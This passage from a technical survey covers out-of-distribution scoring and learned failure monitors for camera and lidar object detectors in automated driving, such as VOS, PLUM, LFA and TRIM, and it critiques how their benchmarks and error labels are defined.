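The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance by the usual spread in each direction. A deviation of 2 units from the mean adds 1 to the squared distance along an axis with a standard deviation of 2, but 16 along an axis with a standard deviation of 0.5. The method fails if the features that would reveal a new object are missing, or if variation in many irrelevant directions outweighs them.

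The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that each class forms one cluster of a particular shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1, stores the vectors of all training objects, and measures the distance from the new vector to the k-th closest stored one:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

A detector that scores an object by its distance to stored training features fails when an unknown object's features are close to those of the training objects. The system must also keep the stored vectors and search them while it runs.

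Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features and logits. The training features vary mostly along certain directions, which together form the main subspace. ViM takes the part of z outside this subspace, the residual z⊥, and multiplies its length by a constant α, which puts it on the same scale as the largest logits in the training data. It then subtracts the logarithm from the energy formula:

ViM(z) = α‖z⊥‖ − log Σ_j e^(c_j)

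A high value means the input has an unusual residual, weak logits or both. An unknown object can still go undetected if its features stay inside the main subspace and produce strong logits.

### Uncertainty and distance are not unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that small changes to these formulas won't make them reliable. A score based on logits measures whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. A score based on features measures whether the features are far from those of the training data. Neither score measures whether the input came from a different distribution, because training only requires a classifier to learn what separates its own classes, not what would distinguish a new class.

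Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a small ResNet-18 trained on three kinds of CIFAR-10 images: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of such images correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, evidently because features that distinguish a cat from a truck do not have to distinguish a cat from a dog. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

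On ImageNet, logit scores made some familiar images look unfamiliar and some unfamiliar images look familiar. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be correct, and the networks were less certain about them. Logit scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got the same confidence as familiar images. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, the softmax score accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images as familiar when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

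Li and colleagues also tested the usual ways to improve out-of-distribution detection. Detection improved slowly with larger networks and more training data. To estimate how well any method based on the features could do, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real monitor would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with a very large network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest set. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images, improved the detection of most new classes but lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on known objects under changed conditions by more than 10%. Adding an "unknown" class worked only when the unknown objects in training resembled those in the test.

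This critique is strongest for new classes that look like known ones. The scores often work better on very different images, and Li and colleagues found that combining features with logits helped some networks on textures. But an engineer can't rely on that, because the features that best recognised one kind of unfamiliar image made the Mahalanobis distance worse at recognising others.

### From images to boxes

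An object detector produces separate logits for each box, and many designs also produce a feature vector for each, so the formulas can score boxes instead of whole images. This is useful on the road, where a scene may be ordinary except for one strange object. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a detector trained on driving images confidently assigning a known class to a moose.

VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, retrains the detector so that its energy score separates unknown objects better. During training it keeps the recent feature vectors of each class and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to them. It then draws random points from the thin outer parts of these distributions and uses them as stand-ins for unknown objects. An additional training loss pushes the energy of real objects below zero and that of the artificial ones above zero. The energy of a box b in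 image x is

E(x, b) = −log Σ_k w_k · e^(f_k(x, b))

where f_k is the logit for class k and w_k is a learned weight that compensates for some classes being much more common than others.

Du and colleagues also created the test that became standard for this task. They trained detectors on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, or on BDD100K, a set of driving images. The unfamiliar images came from COCO and OpenImages and were supposed to contain none of the known classes. With Pascal VOC for training and COCO as the unfamiliar set, a threshold on the ordinary energy score that accepted 95% of the boxes in familiar images also accepted 56.9% of those in unfamiliar ones. VOS reduced this to 47.5% with about the same average precision on known objects.

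In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) ran all five scores and VOS on this test with a Faster R-CNN detector. The table gives the AUROC for separating boxes in familiar images from boxes in the COCO images.

| Score | Trained on Pascal VOC | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 83.2% | 75.9% |
| Energy | 83.6% | 77.5% |
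| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.7% | 90.1% |
| ViM | 74.6% | 90.4% |
| VOS | 89.6% | 86.5% |

The ranking changes with both the training data and the type of detector. Montoya and colleagues found that energy beat the Mahalanobis distance, 86.5% to 59.8%, on one set of COCO images with Faster R-CNN. With the transformer-based RT-DETR, the Mahalanobis distance did better, 96.6% to 68.1%. Some scores don't work with every design. YOLOv8 has no fully connected last layer to supply a feature vector for each box, so a feature score has to use the part of an earlier feature map that lies under the box.

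### Objects that never get a box

All these methods score only the boxes that pass the detector's score threshold, so an object without such a box gets no score. This is common for unknown objects, because detectors are trained to treat everything outside their classes as background. It also happens with known objects, as in most of the misses that Miller and colleagues traced.

The standard test hides this problem. It gives every box the same label as its image, familiar or unfamiliar, even if the box contains no object. Montoya and colleagues give the example of a photograph of camels in which the detector misses the camels and reports a car. A method gets credit for flagging the false car, but the missed camels don't affect its score.

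They also counted the images in which the detector produced no boxes, since these contribute nothing to the result. Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC produced no boxes in 27% of the OpenImages photographs and 36% of the COCO photographs. For the detector trained on driving images, the figures were 59% and 45%. They also found known objects in the supposedly unfamiliar images, including people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables, a Pascal VOC class, in 142. A correct detection of a person in such an image counts against the method. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Weicheng He and colleagues on false detections by YOLO models also counted known objects in these sets.

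Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones, and sorted the resulting 7,767 images into three groups. For a detector trained on Pascal VOC, "near" images show objects similar to known ones, such as zebras and foxes (horses and dogs are known classes), while "far" images show other things. The "farther" images are used with the detector trained on driving data.

The new benchmark compares boxes with the labelled positions of the unknown objects. It counts an object as found if a box overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5 and the method flags that box as unknown. Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects found this way. A second measure is the share that the detector boxed but the method accepted as a known class. The results below are for Faster R-CNN with the energy score on COCO images. The last column is the share of objects without a matching box, calculated by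 subtracting the other two columns from 100%.

| Unknown objects | Flagged as unknown | Accepted as a known class | No matching box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Far | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80.3% |
| Farther | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

Unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones are easier to find but also easier to mistake for known ones. Detectors rarely draw a box around very different objects. Averaged over detectors, the methods found about 14% of the objects that resemble known ones. In the less similar group, methods whose scores use logits found about 3%, and those that use only features found about 9%.

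A method can therefore have a high AUROC but find few unknown objects. On the farther COCO images, the Mahalanobis distance with RT-DETR separated boxes in unfamiliar images from boxes in familiar ones with an AUROC of 99.1%, yet only 25% of the unknown objects were boxed and flagged. Across all methods and detectors, Montoya and colleagues found that the old measures correlated moderately with unknown recall but not with the precision of the "unknown" labels.

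The new measures have weaknesses too, because they rely on labels, which are also incomplete here, and on the detector's score threshold. A lower threshold would give the OOD method more boxes to examine. The farther images are mostly everyday photographs, so the 95% in the table does not estimate how many obstacles a car would overlook.

Unfamiliar images also cause false detections. *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) added images from other domains, containing no target objects, to the test set of several fine-tuned detectors. All the detectors became less accurate, which indicates that they gave high scores to objects that weren't there. A box-level score can be computed for these errors because each false detection has a box.

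### Box size and the choice of layer

Box-level scores also vary with the size of the box and whether it touches the edge of the image, even when the object is familiar. Lee and colleagues measured this using a Mahalanobis distance and one threshold for all boxes, meant to flag 5% of familiar ones. On Pascal VOC, it flagged from 0.05% to 20.1% of familiar boxes, depending on their size and whether they touched the edge. On driving images, the rate reached 36.6% for one group. Small boxes and boxes at the edge had the most excess false alarms. On the road, these would include distant vehicles and people entering the frame.

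PLUM ranks each box only against familiar boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the image edge. In the Pascal VOC test, the false-alarm rate stayed between 0.8% and 7.5% in every group. With the same distance, the average AUROC over COCO and OpenImages rose from 74.2% to 93.0%. The earlier comparison mixed small boxes with large ones, which hid much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar objects.

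PLUM also takes features from an earlier layer than most methods do, at the end of the backbone, before the detector's own layers begin. Lee and colleagues reason, much as Li and colleagues do, that layers trained only to separate the known classes may discard whatever distinguishes an unknown object. Even with the ranking by size, the distance had an AUROC of only 65.0% at the last layer before the logits. This supports the claim that the final layers lose information, but it also suggests that the limit Li and colleagues found by training a linear classifier on last-layer features need not apply to the whole network.

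PLUM had the highest AUROC of the methods compared in the standard test, from 91.5% to 97.5%, but part of that may come from differences between the image collections. To check this, Lee and colleagues placed boxes on empty background. If the score depended only on objects, it would separate background boxes in familiar and unfamiliar images no better than chance, an AUROC of 50%. With Pascal VOC and OpenImages the AUROC was 73.5%, so the score partly depended on which collection a photograph came from. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi in which the advantage of VOS largely disappeared when the familiar and unfamiliar objects both came from COCO.

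### Training a detector to box unknown objects

Better scores cannot help with an object that the detector never boxed, so the remaining option is to change the detector. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) do this in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint them into driving photographs. They used Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, to check that each object had appeared and to draw its box. They then fine-tuned a detector on these images with one extra class for unknown objects.

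They compared the result, SynOE-OD, with VOS and with an ordinary detector, all trained on the same real images. Every box from the ordinary detector counted as unknown, whatever its class. The test sets contain real photographs of obstacles and unusual objects on roads. The table gives the share of these objects that each method found, with the number of false boxes in brackets.

| Test set (unknown objects) | VOS | Ordinary detector | SynOE-OD |
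|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle (557) | 2.9% (17) | 25.5% (144) | 85.2% (471) |
| RoadAnomaly (731) | 39.8% (2,359) | 60.9% (6,772) | 57.3% (1,222) |
| LostAndFound (1,928) | 17.3% (921) | 28.7% (3,932) | 64.6% (2,565) |

VOS found 16 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle, fewer than the ordinary detector did. Its artificial outliers train the detector to classify boxes but not to draw them. SynOE-OD found far more objects in two of the three datasets, although about two thirds of its "unknown" boxes in LostAndFound were wrong.

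Within street scenes, the variety of painted objects seems to matter more than an exact match with the test objects. This bears on the objection by Li and colleagues that an extra class works only for unknown objects similar to those in training. Twenty of the 90 kinds of painted objects also appeared in the test sets. When Ilyas and colleagues left out those 20 kinds, the average precision of the DINO-DETR detector fell by at most 1.5 points. Grounding DINO's fell from 29.2% to 25.6% on LostAndFound, but it fell about as much, to 25.1%, when they instead left out 20 kinds that appeared in no test set. The method did worst on RoadAnomaly, whose web photographs look least like the training images.

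The extra class made the detector slightly worse at finding known objects. For DINO-DETR, average precision fell from 42.3% to 41.4% for pedestrians and from 35.8% to 32.3% for bicycles. Bicycles were rarer in the training data, and the image generator had sometimes painted over them.

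## Learning to predict misses from the detector's own signals

A failure predictor usually learns from the object detector's own mistakes, whereas most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors need only familiar images. Developers run the object detector on labelled data, record the frames where it missed something, and train a small second network to recognise such frames from the detector's intermediate values. In the vehicle, the second network uses those values to estimate the probability of a miss in each new frame.

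### From labelled frames to a trained monitor

In its KITTI experiments, *LFA* (Layer Feature Attention) uses 60% of the dataset's 7,481 labelled driving images to train the detector, 20% to train the failure predictor and 20% for testing, or about 4,490, 1,500 and 1,500 images. The detector starts with weights learned from COCO photographs and trains on its share of KITTI. Its weights then stay frozen, because retraining would change the detector's model scope and make the recorded mistakes out of date.

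The frozen detector then processes the images set aside for the failure predictor. A program compares its boxes with the hand-made labels, marks each image as an error frame or not, and saves the detector's activations, which are the numbers in the backbone's feature maps. Each map has many channels (2,048 in the last stage of ResNet-50, a common backbone), and each channel is a grid with one number per patch of the image. Many monitors keep only a summary of each channel, such as its average over the grid. With ResNet-50, this reduces a frame to a list of 2,048 numbers, which a small classifier can handle much more easily than the full grids, but the list no longer shows where in the image anything was.

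The classifier trains on these lists and their labels. Error frames are often a minority. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2023), the KITTI data had ten error-free frames for every error frame, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would have been right 91% of the time. The usual remedy is to penalize mistakes on the rare class more heavily during training. LFA multiplies the penalty on error frames by the ratio of error-free frames to error frames, which would be ten here.

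### Why the monitor needs images the detector has not seen

The detector's own training images are usually the largest labelled collection available, but they are poor examples for training a failure predictor. A network fits its training images closely and makes few mistakes on them, as did the ResNet that Guérin and colleagues tested. Those mistakes may also be unusual, such as errors on wrongly labelled pictures.

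The detector's activations on its training images are also a problem, because training has adjusted the weights until those images produce clear responses. A predictor that learns to tell hits from misses using those responses may misjudge the weaker ones that new images produce. Held-out images avoid both problems, but setting them aside leaves fewer images for training the detector. They also come from the same dataset, so the predictor learns only from misses in familiar conditions.

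### What counts as an error frame

What the monitor learns to predict depends on the rule for marking error frames. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) averaged each frame's average precision (AP) over the classes and marked the frames with the lowest values as failures. In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and two classes, vehicles and people.

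Suppose a frame shows ten vehicles and one pedestrian, and the detector produces no false positives. The AP of each class is then the share of that class's objects that the detector found.

| What the detector finds | AP, vehicles | AP, people | Mean | Label with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten vehicles, no pedestrian | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | No error |
| Nine vehicles, no pedestrian | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | Error |
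| Six vehicles and the pedestrian | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | No error |

Missing the only pedestrian does not make this an error frame, because 0.50 is not below the cut-off. If the detector also misses one vehicle, however far away, the frame becomes an error frame. If the detector finds the pedestrian, it can miss four vehicles without changing the label, even if one of them is directly ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues show a real KITTI frame that was labelled "no error" although the detector missed a cyclist. AP also falls when the detector reports false objects or places boxes badly, so this kind of monitor can raise an alarm when the detector has missed nothing.

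The monitor's measured performance depends heavily on the cut-off. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the same kind of monitor for YOLOv8 with different cut-offs. When the cut-off rose from 0.4 to 0.7, the monitor's AUROC for separating error frames from the others fell from 0.950 to 0.638 on KITTI and from 0.865 to 0.750 on the driving images of BDD100K. A low cut-off marks only the frames where the detector failed badly, and these are easier to recognise. A higher one also marks frames with slight errors, such as a missed vehicle in the distance.

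The stricter rule in *LFA* marks a frame as an error if any labelled object goes unmatched, so all three rows of the table become error frames. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) applies such a rule to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, and requires an IoU above 0.7 for a match. The rule catches misses that an average would obscure, but it counts a missed parked car at the edge of the sensor's range as much as a missed pedestrian ten metres ahead. Since the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of objects, nearly every frame in busy traffic becomes an error frame.

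A label can instead cover only the objects that matter for the next few seconds. In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) drew an ellipse around the car that reached 30 m ahead, 20 m behind and 10 m to each side. An object counted if any corner of its box was inside the ellipse. Almost every frame had one or two such objects.

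They compared two ways of training on this label. In the simpler one, the monitor still reads activations from the whole point cloud. The other also removes all points outside the ellipse and runs the rest through a copy of the detector's early stages, but this takes more computation and cuts through objects on the border. Cropping raised the AUROC from 0.770 to 0.809 on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, but lowered it from 0.835 to 0.738 on KITTI. KITTI labels only objects in front of the car, so the rear part of the ellipse cannot contribute any misses there.

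A narrower label can also make the task harder. On nuScenes, a monitor that used the last backbone layer of the CenterPoint lidar detector had an AUROC of 0.892 when a miss anywhere around the car counted, but 0.770 when only misses inside the ellipse counted. On KITTI, the AUROC rose slightly with the narrower label, from 0.804 to 0.835. The figures come from separate papers, so the label may not be the only difference.

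*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) narrows the area further, to a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car. Zimmermann and colleagues, whose predictor also uses a second network, limit the label to missed people.

### One frame, several labels

Even after the area is fixed, small choices can change a frame's label. Suppose a lidar frame shows a car 15 m ahead and a pedestrian 20 m ahead, both inside TRIM's corridor. The detector finds the car and also reports a pedestrian, with a score of 0.25, 2.5 m from the pedestrian's labelled position. TRIM's rule accepts detections that score at least 0.1 and whose centre lies within 3 m of the labelled object.

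| Rule or labels | What happens to the pedestrian | Label |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM's rule | The weak box matches her | No error |
| Minimum score raised to 0.3 | Her box disappears | Error |
| Maximum distance cut to 2 m | Her box is too far away to match | Error |
| Annotators overlooked her | She does not count under any rule | No error |

The detector's computation is identical in all four rows, so the score threshold used for labeling should match the one the vehicle's software uses. If the planner ignores boxes below 0.3, it never receives this pedestrian's box, and labeling with a threshold of 0.1 trains the monitor to treat the frame as safe.

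The distance matters for a similar reason, because a box 2.5 m to the side might place the pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the road. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that their label does not distinguish a complete omission from a badly placed box. They also tested distances between 1 m and 4 m, and the AUROC rose as the rule became stricter.

Missing labels affect both training and testing. If a monitor warns of a missed pedestrian who is also unlabelled, the warning counts as a false alarm in testing, and training on the same frame discourages such warnings. *LFA* shows two KITTI frames that count as false alarms. In one, the detector had found distant vehicles that the annotators had not boxed, and in the other it had found an unlabelled bicycle. *LFA* interprets these alarms as a sign that the monitor can pick up gaps in perception. That reading is generous because the detector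 had found these objects. The alarms would be correct only if the frames contained other objects that both the annotators and the detector had missed.

### From traffic signs to activation patterns

Attempts to predict the failures of vision systems are older than deep learning. The survey by Rahman and colleagues starts with a program that judged whether a human-pose estimator had succeeded, then covers ALERT, which predicted the failures of several vision systems from general properties of the input image.

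*Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) describes an early method for flagging an object detector's misses. It builds on the observation that when a detector misses a traffic sign, its feature maps usually still respond strongly at the sign's position. The method therefore looks for strong responses in the parts of the image where the detector reported nothing. It takes the highest value across the channels in each cell of one feature map and keeps only the cells with high values. For each connected patch of these cells, it collects the maximum of each of 4,640 channels. A classifier then decides whether the patch is a missed sign or a strong response to something else.

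On Belgian road images, 90% of the alarm's warnings were correct when its threshold was set to catch 80% of the missed signs. At the same recall, a network that examined the detector's rejected boxes was correct in 49% of its warnings. The alarm's precision was 91% on German images and fell to 76.5% on the Belgian images with simulated fog.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether lowering the detector's score threshold would do the same job. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the Belgian signs in normal weather, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. Reducing the miss rate to 25% in rain or fog would have required accepting every box the detector proposed.

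These results have two limits. The recall figures count only missed signs that left an excited region, so they exclude signs that caused no strong response. The alarm was also trained on the detector's own training images rather than held-out ones, although it still worked well on new images.

The 2020 work on per-frame average precision (AP) judged whole frames instead of searching for regions. For each channel in the last backbone layer, it took the mean, maximum and standard deviation over the grid, and a classifier predicted from these numbers whether the frame's AP would fall below the cut-off. With Faster R-CNN and two backbone sizes, the AUROC was 0.90 and 0.85 on KITTI, and 0.82 and 0.80 on BDD100K. When the detector and monitor were both tested on a dataset they had not been trained on, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, depending on the backbone and the training dataset.

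Yatbaz and colleagues at the University of Warwick kept the full activation grids instead of summaries. In 2023 they applied activation shaping, a technique from OOD detection that sets the weakest activations to zero, typically the lowest 70% to 90%. A ResNet-18 then reads the pruned grids. On BDD100K, pruning reduced the monitor's share of missed error frames by 14%. In 2024 they ran a larger comparison between this method and the 2020 channel statistics, using AP below 0.5 as the error label. FCOS in the table is a single-stage detector.

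| Detector and data | Statistics: AUROC | Statistics: error frames missed | Pruned grids: AUROC | Pruned grids: error frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, BDD100K | 0.837 | 19.8% | 0.810 | 10.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.825 | 35.0% | 0.768 | 16.8% |
| FCOS, KITTI | 0.832 | 31.6% | 0.841 | 49.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.840 | 43.0% | 0.830 | 35.5% |

The pruned grids missed fewer error frames on the larger dataset, although their AUROC was lower there. The share of error frames missed was also unstable. On BDD100K with FCOS, the AUROC was almost the same with 75% of the activations pruned (0.810) as with 85% pruned (0.807), but the share of error frames missed rose from 11% to 35%.

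The monitors transferred badly between the two datasets. When trained on one and tested on the other, those using the statistics had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.66 with these two detectors, and those using the pruned grids had 0.43 to 0.64. Some monitors classified nearly every frame the same way. A failure predictor trained only on frames from one city's streets may be of little use elsewhere, even if it still produces confident probabilities.

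With lidar, an earlier layer worked better than the last one. Less than 1% of the values in a lidar detector's activation grids are nonzero, because most of the space around a car contains no points. On nuScenes, the middle layer of CenterPoint's backbone gave an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.892 for the last layer, and an earlier layer also did better on KITTI. The earliest grids are large, though, and a monitor that used them took 54 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, compared with 5 for the last layer.

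### LFA: letting the monitor weigh the layers

All these camera monitors need a person to choose the layer, whereas LFA learns the choice. It averages every channel in each of the four stages of a ResNet-50 backbone, which gives lists of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. A learned linear step then converts the lists to vectors of the same length so that the layers can be compared.

A small transformer block then combines them. It adds a fifth vector, a summary token that starts out the same for every frame, and computes how much this token should take from each of the others. The weight of layer ℓ is

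α_ℓ = e^(q·k_ℓ / √d) / Σ_m e^(q·k_m / √d)

where q is a vector computed from the summary token, k_ℓ is one computed from layer ℓ, and d is their length. The sum runs over the four layers and the summary token itself. The weights add up to 1 and can differ from frame to frame. Two further layers turn the summary into the probability of an error frame. The whole monitor has 1.8 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for the ResNet-18 that reads full activation grids.

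The experiments use two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR. The table compares LFA with a monitor that uses only the last layer.

| Detector and data | LFA: AUROC | LFA: error frames missed | Last layer: AUROC | Last layer: error frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.912 | 21.0% | 0.891 | 6.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.842 | 19.9% | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.805 | 13.2% | 0.774 | 33.3% |
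| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.716 | 3.1% | 0.697 | 4.2% |

LFA has the higher AUROC in every row, but with DETR on KITTI it misses 21 of every 100 error frames, while the simpler monitor misses six. This is possible because AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks the frames, whereas the share of missed errors also depends on the alarm threshold. *LFA* attributes the result to DETR's accuracy on KITTI, which left few error frames and so an unbalanced training set. Lowering LFA's threshold could catch more errors, but *LFA* does not report false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how many more false alarms this would cause.

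The monitor in the last row of the table has the opposite problem. It catches 97% of the error frames, but its AUROC is only 0.716, so it must also flag a large share of the frames without an error.

Learning the weights worked somewhat better than averaging the four layers. With averaging, the AUROC for Faster R-CNN on KITTI fell from 0.842 to 0.820, and the share of missed error frames rose from 20% to 28%. Joining the four lists end to end gave nearly the same result as averaging. The second stage received half of the learned weight on KITTI, while the third received two thirds on BDD100K. *LFA* suggests that the more varied weather and light in BDD100K make the abstract features of deeper layers more reliable than fine detail. The weights are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they reflect only how the monitor combined its inputs.

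### TRIM: adding the last few seconds

A pedestrian who disappears behind a van was often visible a second earlier, and a monitor that judges each frame alone cannot use this. TRIM reads several lidar frames in a row. It attaches to a frozen CenterPoint detector at three points: two blocks of the backbone, with 128 and 256 channels, and the neck, a later stage with 256 channels that merges features of different resolutions. For each channel it records five statistics over the grid:

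s_c = [mean, standard deviation, maximum, 5th percentile, 95th percentile]

With 640 channels, this makes 3,200 numbers per frame. TRIM scales the numbers from each of the three points to the same length so that none dominates, then passes the numbers from four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to a small network. The network could run live in a car because its causal convolutions combine each frame only with earlier ones. It adds about 0.16 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to run the detector and extract the statistics.

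Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on 700 nuScenes drives, using 140 of them to choose settings, and tested it on 150 others. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) were error frames. They do not say whether the ready-made CenterPoint detector had already trained on those 700 drives. If it had, TRIM learned from the detector's behavior on data it had already seen, which held-out data are meant to avoid, although error frames were almost as common in those drives (14%) as in the test drives.

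The table gives the AUROC for separating error frames from the others. The best version of TRIM leaves out the neck.

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest detection score in the frame, reversed | 0.436 |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 |
| Two backbone blocks, one frame | 0.686 |
| Two backbone blocks, four frames | 0.704 |

The two trained versions differ only in the number of frames, so the AUROC gain of 0.018 comes from the extra time steps. The gain is small but larger than the variation of about 0.003 between training runs. That variation does not include the effect of which drives were chosen. The AUROC was 0.736 on the drives used for choosing settings and 0.704 on the test drives, a larger difference than the gain. Frames from the same drive also resemble one another, so the 918 error frames are weaker evidence than 918 independent frames would be.

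Most of the benefit of using more frames came from the second one. In the version with all three attachment points, the AUROC rose from 0.679 with one frame to 0.694 with two, and stayed between 0.692 and 0.697 with up to eight. The choice of layer mattered as much as the number of frames. A monitor attached only to the neck reached 0.637 and one attached only to the second block reached 0.694, so adding the neck to the two blocks made the monitor worse.

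With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the four-frame monitor catches 66% of the error frames and flags 37% of the error-free ones, while the one-frame version catches 74% and flags 47%. Yatbaz and colleagues describe TRIM as a lightweight supervisory signal to combine with other evidence, not as a standalone safety mechanism, because it would have to flag about three quarters of the error-free frames to catch 95% of the errors.

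### Why the detector's confidence pointed the wrong way

The simplest monitor in the TRIM experiments raises an alarm when the detector's highest score in a frame is low. Its AUROC was 0.436, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it tended to rate error frames as slightly safer than the rest. Averaging over four frames lowered the AUROC to 0.423.

Yatbaz and colleagues think this is probably because error frames tend to contain more objects. The highest score in a frame comes from its easiest object, even when the detector misses a harder one. On a quiet road with one distant car, the detector may find the car with a score of 0.6 and miss nothing. At a busy junction, it may score the nearest bus at 0.95 but miss a pedestrian behind it, so the monitor ranks the junction as safer. The effect grows with the number of objects. If each object has an independent 20% chance of scoring above 0.9,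 a frame with two objects has a 36% chance of containing at least one such score, and a frame with twelve has a 93% chance.

The average score has a different weakness, which is that a miss can raise it. Suppose a detector keeps only boxes scoring above 0.5, and it scores three cars at 0.9 and a pedestrian at 0.55, for a mean of 0.81. If the pedestrian's score drops to 0.45, her box is discarded and the mean rises to 0.9. In the 2020 experiments, the mean confidence of all boxes scoring above 0.5 had an AUROC of only 0.32 and 0.36 on KITTI, though it reached about 0.66 on BDD100K.

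A trained classifier might still learn something useful from the whole set of scores. *LFA* reports AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.85 for a baseline, SF, that it describes as using only the detector's confidence scores. However, Yatbaz and colleagues use the same abbreviation for statistics of the activations, so it is unclear how much of this result comes from the confidence scores.

Confidence is more useful for predicting false detections than misses, and internal features help there too. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), a predictor with access to these features ranked wrong boxes better than one limited to scores and box data in 15 of 16 conditions. Its probability estimates had a better Brier score, a standard measure of their accuracy, in only 4 of the 16.

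### What the monitors are picking up

An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that the activations contain information about misses, but not that the monitor has found a trace of the missed object, as the traffic-sign alarm does when it points to a region. Crowded streets, heavy occlusion and distant objects with few lidar points all make misses more likely, so a monitor can do quite well by recognising such scenes.

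Several results suggest that much of what a detector's activations reveal about its failures can be learned from the image alone, without access to the detector. In the 2020 experiments, Rahman and colleagues also gave the monitor features from two networks unconnected to the detector, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and one trained to recognise types of place. With these features, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.85, compared with 0.80 to 0.90 with the detector's own statistics.

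Rahman and colleagues used the number of boxes scoring above 0.5 as an alarm signal, expecting crowded frames to be harder. On KITTI this gave AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.11, so the count predicted well but in the wrong direction. If few boxes raised the alarm instead, the AUROCs would be 0.87 and 0.89. With the larger backbone, that would beat every trained monitor in their comparison.

Whether sparse or crowded frames fail more often probably depends on how failure is labeled. If failure means low average precision, a single miss in a frame with one or two objects is enough to ruin the score, so sparse frames fail more often. If failure means missing any object, each additional object is another chance to fail, which fits the more crowded error frames in TRIM. A monitor can therefore use object count as a shortcut under either label, and its AUROC is weak evidence that it can predict misses until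 it is compared with the AUROC from object count alone.

The TRIM results are consistent with the monitor detecting a slowly changing property of the scene, such as traffic density. With all three attachment points, its AUROC was 0.692 for the current label, 0.697 for the label half a second ahead, and 0.687 for the label 1.5 seconds ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that a miss lasting several frames would have a similar effect. Early lidar layers may work well because they are closest to the raw points, and so to the number of laser returns from each object.

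Poor lighting can also lead to misses that a monitor fails to flag. In a KITTI image of a dim street, Faster R-CNN missed a cyclist and pedestrians in the dark areas, and Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor classified the frame as error-free. The monitor uses the same activations as the detector, so if a person in the dark barely changes them, neither network has much evidence that the person is there.

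A monitor of scene difficulty can still be useful, for example to slow a car down where its detector tends to fail. But it would flag a busy junction whether or not the detector had missed someone there.

Fairly simple experiments could separate the two explanations. One is to train a baseline only on the number of boxes, their distances and the number of lidar points in the corridor, and to report how much the activations add. Neither *LFA* nor *TRIM* includes such a baseline. Another is to compare the AUROC among frames with the same number of labelled objects, where crowding can't raise the score.

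Running two detectors on the same frames would be a stricter test. In one KITTI scene, Faster R-CNN missed pedestrians and cyclists while YOLOv8 missed nothing. The scene is equally crowded and dark for both, so a monitor that measures only difficulty would make the same prediction for each detector. A monitor that uses the state of its own detector should predict misses for Faster R-CNN but not for YOLOv8.

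Consecutive frames allow a similar comparison. Yatbaz and colleagues plan to move from labeling whole frames to marking the moment a miss begins. The traffic hardly changes between the last frame in which the detector reports a pedestrian and the first in which it doesn't, so if the alarm score jumps at that moment, the monitor has detected the miss itself rather than a change in the scene.

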